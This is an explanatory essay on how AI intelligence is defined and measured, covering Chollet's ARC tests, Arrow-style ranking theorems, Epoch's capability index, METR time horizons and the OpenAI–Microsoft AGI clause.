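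Yudkowsky admitted that we can't calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to aim at. It is most useful where we already know the goal and can count the outcomes, but in those cases engineers can often compare the outcomes directly instead.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, puts efficiency at the centre of the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task tells us little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

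value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are the useful information that the system starts with, and experience is the useful new information that it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in training and what was built in. The value of each task is how much we care about it.

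Suppose two systems each start with priors of 0.1 and learn a game to a skill of 1. The game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If the first system needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 0.5, they score 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first system is more intelligent, although both play equally well.

Legg and Hutter would score some machines very differently from Chollet. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter would give this machine a high score if it did well in enough environments, because they "simply do not care" how it works. Chollet would give it almost no credit, because it starts with all the answers and has nothing to learn. Ordinary usage supports both views to some extent. We call people intelligent for solving hard problems,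 but think them less intelligent if we learn they had memorised the answers.

Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet about which tasks should count. They want a scale that isn't biased towards any species. Chollet thinks we can only measure intelligence relative to some range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we currently know how to assess. He calls the value of each task subjective and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. His formula uses the same kind of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so it also can't be calculated exactly and depends to some extent on a reference machine.

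### From the formula to the ARC tests

To make his definition usable, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first with some rule applied, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no language, only basic ideas that Chollet thinks humans are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

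ARC counts how many tasks each test-taker solves rather than calculating Chollet's formula. Giving everyone the same few examples and requiring little prior knowledge is meant to hold the formula's denominator constant. This works only if nobody can practise. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, thinks that AI systems have in effect practised for the first two versions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that developers can have a model invent millions of similar tasks and train on the solutions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to particular numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

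The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score for each level is roughly

(human actions / AI actions)²,

so a system that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. The foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them different from the public ones.

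Counting actions measures experience directly but leaves out the other resources a system uses. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this an "opinionated decision". Squaring the ratio is also a choice, as is the baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished each level, so it ignores those who gave up. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

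### What the two scores for GPT-6 Astra measure

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading AI systems all scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 then set a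 new record of 30.2%.

The foundation now reports results from both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning. These are the best results for each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the two harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
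|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down, so the score partly measures how well it takes notes. That might also explain why it did better with no reasoning than with a little, since a model that does no private reasoning can't lose any.

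ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model the same, and expects that a future AGI would manage with it. Equal treatment makes the harness a reasonable way to compare models, but the other harness seems fairer for measuring how efficiently a system learns. Chollet defines a learner as something that updates its internal state as it gains experience, so the standard harness changes the learner by deleting part of that state after every move. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

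The harness that retains the model's reasoning contains no strategies for particular games, and it worked on private games. A harness that contained such strategies would be a different case. In early tests, one that researchers had built for a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it could keep its reasoning. People would do far better than Astra if we counted money instead of actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Legg and Hutter would leave such costs out. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just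 because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, a machine isn't less intelligent because it costs more to run.

Newer models have come close to the maximum score on the third version of the test. The scores below are from ARC Prize's published results table.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
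| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

The second and third versions rank the top three models in the same order, which is some evidence that they measure related things. But Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind the leaders on the first version and more than 95 points behind on the third, where it also scores below DeepSeek's model. An engineer with only the first test would have had little warning of this. GPT-6.2 already has the maximum score on the third version, so that test can't measure whether its successor learns faster.

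It is less clear what a high score predicts outside the tests. Chollet wanted designers to measure how success on a benchmark relates to success on real tasks. For evidence of this, *ARC-AGI-3* mainly cites the first version of ARC, which detected the arrival of models that reason before answering, soon before such models became very useful to programmers. That is a real success, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have been a poor guide to its ability in mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

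### What exactness bought

Legg and Hutter hoped that a precise definition of intelligence would attract equally precise criticism, and it did. Hutter himself, working with Leike, proved that the formula allows an agent that does nothing to score close to the maximum, which nobody could have proved about a dictionary definition.

These definitions still require judgement. People who disagree about what "intelligent" means can now disagree about the reference machine, the agent's preferences, the value of each task or what the harness should remember. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, someone has to decide how much weight each environment gets. But these choices are now explicit, so we can change one and check whether a comparison still holds. In the example with two environments, P beats Q whenever the first environment's weight is more than five-sixths of the second's, so people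 who disagree about the exact weights may still agree that P beats Q.

We can check the ARC results in the same way. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With a harness that keeps their reasoning, Astra scored 98.6% on the private games, while Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public ones. So Astra is better at these games with either harness, but whether it meets the threshold set by the human baseline depends on the harness.

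## Ranking AI systems on a single scale

Suppose one AI system scores 100 on mathematics and 0 on writing, and another scores 45 on both. The first has the higher arithmetic mean (50 against 45), but the second has the higher geometric mean (45 against 0), which is the square root of the product of the two scores.

Which mean is better depends on what we want the systems to do. Suppose the scores are success rates. If half the jobs require only mathematics and the other half only writing, the first system will complete 50% of them and the second 45%. If every job requires both, such as solving a problem and then writing a report on it, the first system will complete none. The second will complete about 20% (0.45 × 0.45), provided its failures at the two steps are unrelated.

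We can avoid this choice when one system dominates the other. A system that scores 60 and 50 beats the one that scores 45 and 45 by either mean, and by any other method that rewards doing better at everything. For the remaining pairs we have to combine the scores, and any method of combining them has mathematical limits.

### Abilities as voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining voters' preferences into one ranking for society. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent", replacing the voters with the separate aspects of health or intelligence.

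Suppose we know which of any two systems is better at each ability, but not by how much, and we cannot compare a lead in one ability with a lead in another. We might want a method of ranking that meets five conditions:

- It works whatever the systems' results are.
- It ranks every pair of systems, possibly as equals, and never ranks them in a circle.
- A system that is better than another at every ability ranks above it.
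- The order of two systems depends only on their own results, not on how a third system did.
- No single ability always settles the order by itself.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions if there are at least three systems and a finite number of abilities. For example, we could rank one system above another if it is better at most abilities. But suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C in mathematics, B, C, A in writing and C, A, B in programming. Then A beats B at two of the three abilities, B beats C at two, and C beats A at two, so this method can't put them in order.

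Awarding points for each system's place on each test avoids circular rankings, but it breaks the condition that the order of two systems must not depend on a third. Suppose three systems take five tests, and we award 2 points for first place and 1 for second.

| Tests | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. Without C, A would rank first because it beats B on three of the five tests. So a company could change which of its two rivals leads a table like this by releasing a third model that does worse than both overall.

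We can get around the theorem by ranking only the pairs in which one system dominates. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call this the Strong Pareto Rule, and think it leaves far too many pairs unranked. They prefer to use more information than the order of the systems on each ability. If we know how large each lead is, and how much a lead in one ability is worth compared with a lead in another, we can add up weighted scores. If every score has a true zero and never falls below it, we can multiply the scores instead, as in the geometric mean.

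Multiplying scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the units. Suppose that in an hour system A solves 4 problems and writes 2 pages, while system B solves 2 problems and writes 5 pages. Adding the numbers puts B ahead, 7 to 6. If we count problems per eight-hour day but pages per hour, adding puts A ahead, 34 to 21. Multiplying puts B ahead either way, 10 to 8 or 80 to 64. But we could give one ability more influence by squaring its score before multiplying, and the theorems don't determine whether we should.

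### Abilities on different kinds of scale

AI developers measure different abilities on different types of scale. Tasks completed per hour form a ratio scale, standardised test scores form an interval scale at best, and judges who can say only which of two essays is better provide an ordinal scale. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a theorem about mixtures of scale types. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses the theorem in detail.

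Khmelnitskaya sorts abilities into two or more groups, each with its own type of scale, and assumes that we can't compare scores across groups. She keeps most of Arrow's conditions and adds three more. Two systems with equal scores at every ability must rank equally, a tiny change in scores must not overturn a clear lead, and the ranking must stay the same if we change the units on any group's scale (or, on an ordinal scale, relabel the scores in any way that keeps their order). Under these conditions, the ranking depends on only one group of abilities, and the other groups don't even break ties.

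A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. Suppose a new version of a system gains one point in reasoning, loses one point in writing, and counts as better overall. If we can stretch the two scales separately without changing the ranking, a version that gains a thousandth of a point in reasoning and loses a thousand points in writing must also count as better. Any gain in reasoning therefore outweighs any loss in writing. Writing can't break ties either, because then the tiniest loss in reasoning would reverse the result, which the condition about tiny changes forbids.

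This is hard to accept, since an ability that never affects how intelligent something is would not be part of intelligence. Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to avoid this conclusion. We could drop the condition about tiny changes, but then the slightest lead in one ability may outweigh enormous deficits in all the others. We could also stop requiring the method to work for every possible set of results, but similar theorems hold for much smaller sets if the systems are varied enough.

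Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject the condition about units, because it does not distinguish between two kinds of change. Suppose two people measure some boxes, and the second person's numbers are all twice the first's. The second person may have used half-inches instead of inches, or may believe the boxes are twice as big. Khmelnitskaya's framework contains only the numbers, so the two cases are identical in it. A change of units should not affect a ranking, but a real difference in size might.

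They therefore propose ranking quantities such as 5 kilograms rather than bare numbers such as 5. We can then say that one extra task per hour is worth two extra points on a test, and convert the rule if we start counting tasks per day. In the simplified argument above, the version that loses a thousand points in writing is a different system from the one that loses one point, so we can judge it differently.

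This shows that mixed scales don't rule out an overall ranking, but it doesn't determine how many points an extra task is worth. Hedden and Nebel suspect that no single method suits every concept, and allow that for some concepts there may be no fact about which method is correct.

### When "smarter" is vague

D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that if several methods are equally acceptable, the comparative "smarter than" is itself vague. On their account, "x is smarter than y" is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable method, definitely false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

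In their example, Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. They imagine a long series of possible versions of Suzy. Every version has somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but it is hard to believe that any one small improvement takes her from less healthy than Bill to healthier.

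Some philosophers would say that neither Bill nor a Suzy in the middle of the series is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to think that one of them is, but that it is indeterminate which. On either view, someone choosing between two AI systems related in this way has no reason to prefer one to the other, so the disagreement matters for the logic of comparison but hardly at all for the choice.

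An engineer can apply this account as we did when comparing systems under Model X and Model Y, by checking whether one system ranks higher under every weighting that suits the purpose. People who disagree about the exact weights often agree on some limits. A law firm might not know how to weigh accuracy against speed, but it can probably rule out any weighting on which speed counts ten times as much as accuracy.

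### Environments as voters

Legg and Hutter add up an agent's expected rewards across all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) instead compares two agents by election, counting each environment as a vote for the agent that would earn more total reward there. Arrow's impossibility theorem would apply if the number of environments were finite, but there are infinitely many, and the theorem doesn't hold for infinitely many voters.

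We then need to list the sets of environments that are large or important enough to win the election. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a list that meets four conditions. The empty set never wins, a winning set still wins if we add more environments, the overlap of two winning sets also wins, and for any set, either it or the set of all the other environments wins. These conditions rule out circular rankings, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, A beats C in their overlap, which also wins.

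To prevent a dictatorship, Alexander requires that no single environment can decide the ranking by itself, and it follows that no finite set of environments can either. So even if A beats B in a million tested environments, how they rank depends entirely on the untested ones. Mathematicians have proved that suitable lists of deciding sets exist, but in a precise sense nobody can write one down. This makes the method useless for choosing between real systems, and Alexander says that Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins, draws and losses, are "infinitely more practical".

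Like Elo ratings, the election does not depend on how large each victory is. Alexander defends this by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger. Ignoring the size of victories also lets him prove theorems that would fail if agents were compared by their summed rewards. The table shows how four agents do in two environments.

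| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| A′ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B′ | 5 | 5 | 10 |

By their totals, A is better than A′ and B is better than B′. But if A and B work as a team, with A handling the first environment and B the second, they earn only 4 + 4 = 8, while A′ and B′ earn 10 with the same division of work. Assigning work to several AI systems by their average scores can therefore produce a weaker team. Alexander proved that this can't happen under his method if the team decides who acts by whether the first observation is even or odd.

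Alexander also proved that no single environment is enough to measure intelligence. For any agent in a given environment, there is another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's moves from memory, and earns the same reward there. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers is a practical example.

### The AGI score and its rival

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It scores systems on ten abilities rather than across all possible environments. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10% to the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

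| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

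GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so it ranks higher whatever positive weights the abilities are given. Hendrycks and colleagues' more detailed scores for the parts of each ability show the same pattern.

The method also makes the well-educated adult dominate GPT-5, because no system can score more than 10% for any ability. GPT-5 gets no credit for mathematical ability beyond the level the test requires. The scores therefore measure how much of the adult's range a system covers, and we can't conclude from them that the adult is better at everything.

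The total also depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as one reasonable choice among several. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any long-term memories, so they recommend reporting the separate scores too. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. An arithmetic mean doesn't fit this comparison well, because it lets high scores make up for a very low one.

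Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean for this reason and uses a family of means instead. If s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores for n abilities, then

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values of p give the weakest abilities even more influence. In the example at the start of this section, the system that scores 100 and 0 ranks above the one that scores 45 and 45 only if p is above about 0.87.

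Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results to get the final score. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58% rather than 57%.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls so steeply mainly because it got zero for storing memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. The result depends heavily on this choice. With Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 39% if the zero is replaced with one hundredth, 15% with one millionth and 8% with one billionth. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory precisely enough to say which is right, so the 24% is not a very reliable measure of its distance from AGI.

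Fourati supports the lower score by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests need not mean the same thing. If ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles, GPT-5 would have scored higher without any change in the model.

The choice between the two measures matters more for deciding what to improve. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% of the adult level, its total under equal weights would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. A team trying to raise the geometric mean would almost certainly start with memory, while one trying to raise the total might work on vision or speed instead.

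Both measures put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4, and no mean in the family could reverse that order, because GPT-5 scores no lower than GPT-4 on any component. The measures are of limited use for comparing newer models because people have to score them by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, and in August 2026 their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

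### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, updates its ranking much more often. Few models have taken all the same tests, and old tests stop being informative once every new model scores close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines results from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a relative of Rasch's model of how people answer test questions. As Epoch AI explains in its methodology, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

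1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the results, without using release dates or the amount of computing power.

A single scale makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 30% and B scores 50% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 20% and C scores 50% on a hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, A is 8.5 points below B, and B is 13.9 points below C. So C is about 22 points above A.

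Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as Celsius used melting ice and boiling water. The sizes of the other gaps depend on the shape of the curve in the formula, and a different curve could stretch some gaps and shrink others without changing the order. Claims about the speed of progress therefore depend on the curve too. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scale to look for sudden accelerations. Both the comparison and the search assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch calls the work "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks together.

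Epoch also publishes 90% intervals, which show how uncertain the scores are.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The intervals for o1-mini and o3 are far apart, so we can be confident about their order on this scale. The intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, which makes their order less certain.

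In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 174, Fable 5.2 should score 50%. Astra should score about 40% if the benchmark has a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and about 26% if the slope is 0.21, as Epoch estimates for ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI itself, which has a difficulty of about 145, both should score over 99%.

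The formula also implies that the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark, apart from random variation. This is often false. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

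### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports results in a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a human expert. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on tasks that were mostly about software, and recorded which ones AI models completed. A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For a task that takes a person time t, the estimated chance of success is

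1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))),

where β shows how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6, it should complete 77% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 23% of those that take four hours.

A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, whatever curve we prefer. But the model with the longer horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, since a two-hour task may be only slightly harder than a one-hour task. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

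The ranking can also depend on the success rate we choose. Suppose model X has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.4, while model Y has a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 0.8. X ranks higher at a 50% success rate, but at 80% its horizon is only about 22 minutes, while Y's is 54 minutes. Epoch's formula excludes such reversals because it gives a slope to each benchmark but not to each model.

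In a 2025 paper, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already complete nearly all of the tasks. Measuring the horizons of the more capable models that have appeared since requires much longer tasks, which are expensive because people have to complete them too.

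### How much one factor explains

A single ranking makes more sense if one factor accounts for most of the differences between models. The studies of language models described earlier found that one factor accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the variance in benchmark scores, partly because newer models are better at most things. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training, which fits Sühr and colleagues' suggestion that the factor reflects little besides computing power.

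Epoch AI found a second pattern in its data, which a single score leaves out. It called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most clearly. These models tended to do better at tasks that require a series of actions, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall capability would suggest.

To see what a factor of this strength implies for dominance, suppose it accounts for 75% of the variance on each of ten benchmarks, and the rest of each score is normally distributed and unrelated to the others. The table shows the chances that the model with more of the general factor also leads on the benchmarks.

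| Lead in the general factor | Chance of leading on a given benchmark | Chance of leading on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 99% | 93% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 55% | 0.25% |

A strong general factor therefore makes it easy to rank models that differ widely in overall ability, but it hardly helps to rank models of similar ability. Most people who consult a leaderboard are choosing between similar models.

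The factor also can't be better than the benchmarks that go into it. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. This is a serious omission because small differences are often due to chance. If two models score 78% and 74% on different samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so the four-point lead is very weak evidence that the first model is better.

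Bean and colleagues also found that about half of the benchmarks were supposed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define it clearly. Others tested several skills at once, so a model may solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark because it didn't present the answer in the required format. Combining 41 benchmarks can average out some of these errors, but not errors that many benchmarks share. If most of the 41 rewarded following formatting instructions, the general factor would partly measure that skill.

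### Which rankings survive a change of weights

GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 whatever positive weights are given to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Reversing the order would require adding an ability at which GPT-4 is better and giving it enormous weight, and it is hard to think of one that would justify this. Two systems as far apart on Epoch's index as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, which differ by 44 points, should also keep their order under most weightings of the skills the index covers.

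GPT-6 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.1 for someone who cares only about mathematics, and below it for someone who cares only about software engineering. Both preferences are reasonable, so there is no definite answer to which model is smarter overall. Astra's two-point lead on the whole index is also smaller than the width of every interval in the table above, so it might not be real even with Epoch's choice of benchmarks.

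Choosing benchmarks amounts to choosing weights. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, present a benchmark of 206 tasks by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. They criticise the selection of domains by share of the economy in other benchmarks, and instead choose domains where they expect the best models to matter most. They include chip design, cybersecurity and trading, but not government or real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on their benchmark, although they describe it as bad at software engineering. A software company and a government department would both have good reasons to use a different set of tasks.

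Even a reliable ranking doesn't show that the top model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

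## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence in a contract and a bill

A software team can often work with a comparison such as "smarter than", but a contract or a criminal law needs a threshold, because a court may have to decide whether someone has crossed it. Until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology under its contract with OpenAI once OpenAI built AGI. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who build superintelligence.

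### The AGI clause

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that their agreement included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

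The charter's definition is at least partly testable, because we can compare people and machines at particular jobs. But somebody has to decide what "most" work means. A system that outperforms humans at bookkeeping and translation but not at nursing is ahead in two of the three occupations, yet nurses may work more hours than bookkeepers and translators combined. If we instead weight each job by what customers pay for it, a system can stop counting as AGI without becoming less capable. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on work that a system does better than people, and $40 billion on everything else. The system then outperforms humans at 60% of the work. If competition from cheap machines cuts the $60 billion to $20 billion, the system's share falls to a third, and it no longer counts as AGI.

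The companies' 2023 agreement instead defined AGI by profit. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. An accountant can check profits, but the figure had nothing to do with human abilities. If the investors had negotiated for twice as much, AGI would have required about $200 billion. A popular product could have qualified without being very intelligent, and a brilliant system might have earned too little if its competitors were equally good. Because the wording referred to the ability to generate profits, the companies could also have disagreed about forecasts until the money came in.

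In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Less would now depend on that declaration. Fortune reported that Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they reached AGI, but would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods only until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not give the panel's criteria. In February 2026 the companies said that "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, but they did not publish it.

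New terms followed on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| Version | What people could check | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
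| Charter, 2018 | Performance at particular jobs | How much each job counts |
| Agreement of 2023 | Profits, once OpenAI had earned them | Any comparison with humans |
| Terms of October 2025 | Whether the panel had verified AGI | Public criteria for the panel |
| Terms of April 2026 | Dates and a cap on payments | AGI itself |

Each change made disputes easier to settle, and the last replaced AGI with fixed dates. The companies had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, so this doesn't prove that no AGI clause could work. But both had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, and after almost seven years they preferred a contract that didn't mention AGI.

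### Two declarations without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later, on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have had to check a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but by September 2026 no contract between OpenAI and Microsoft required anyone to check one.

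Huang was hardly a neutral judge. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The declaration was also his second of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, noticed that neither man had given a definition or a test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) therefore assesses Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. Some of Astra's results are very strong, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Others are far from perfect, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates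 a computer.

The Society had no results to report for many of the older tests. For example, nobody had tested Astra with Alan Turing's imitation game, so the Society could only cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Its list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a set of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

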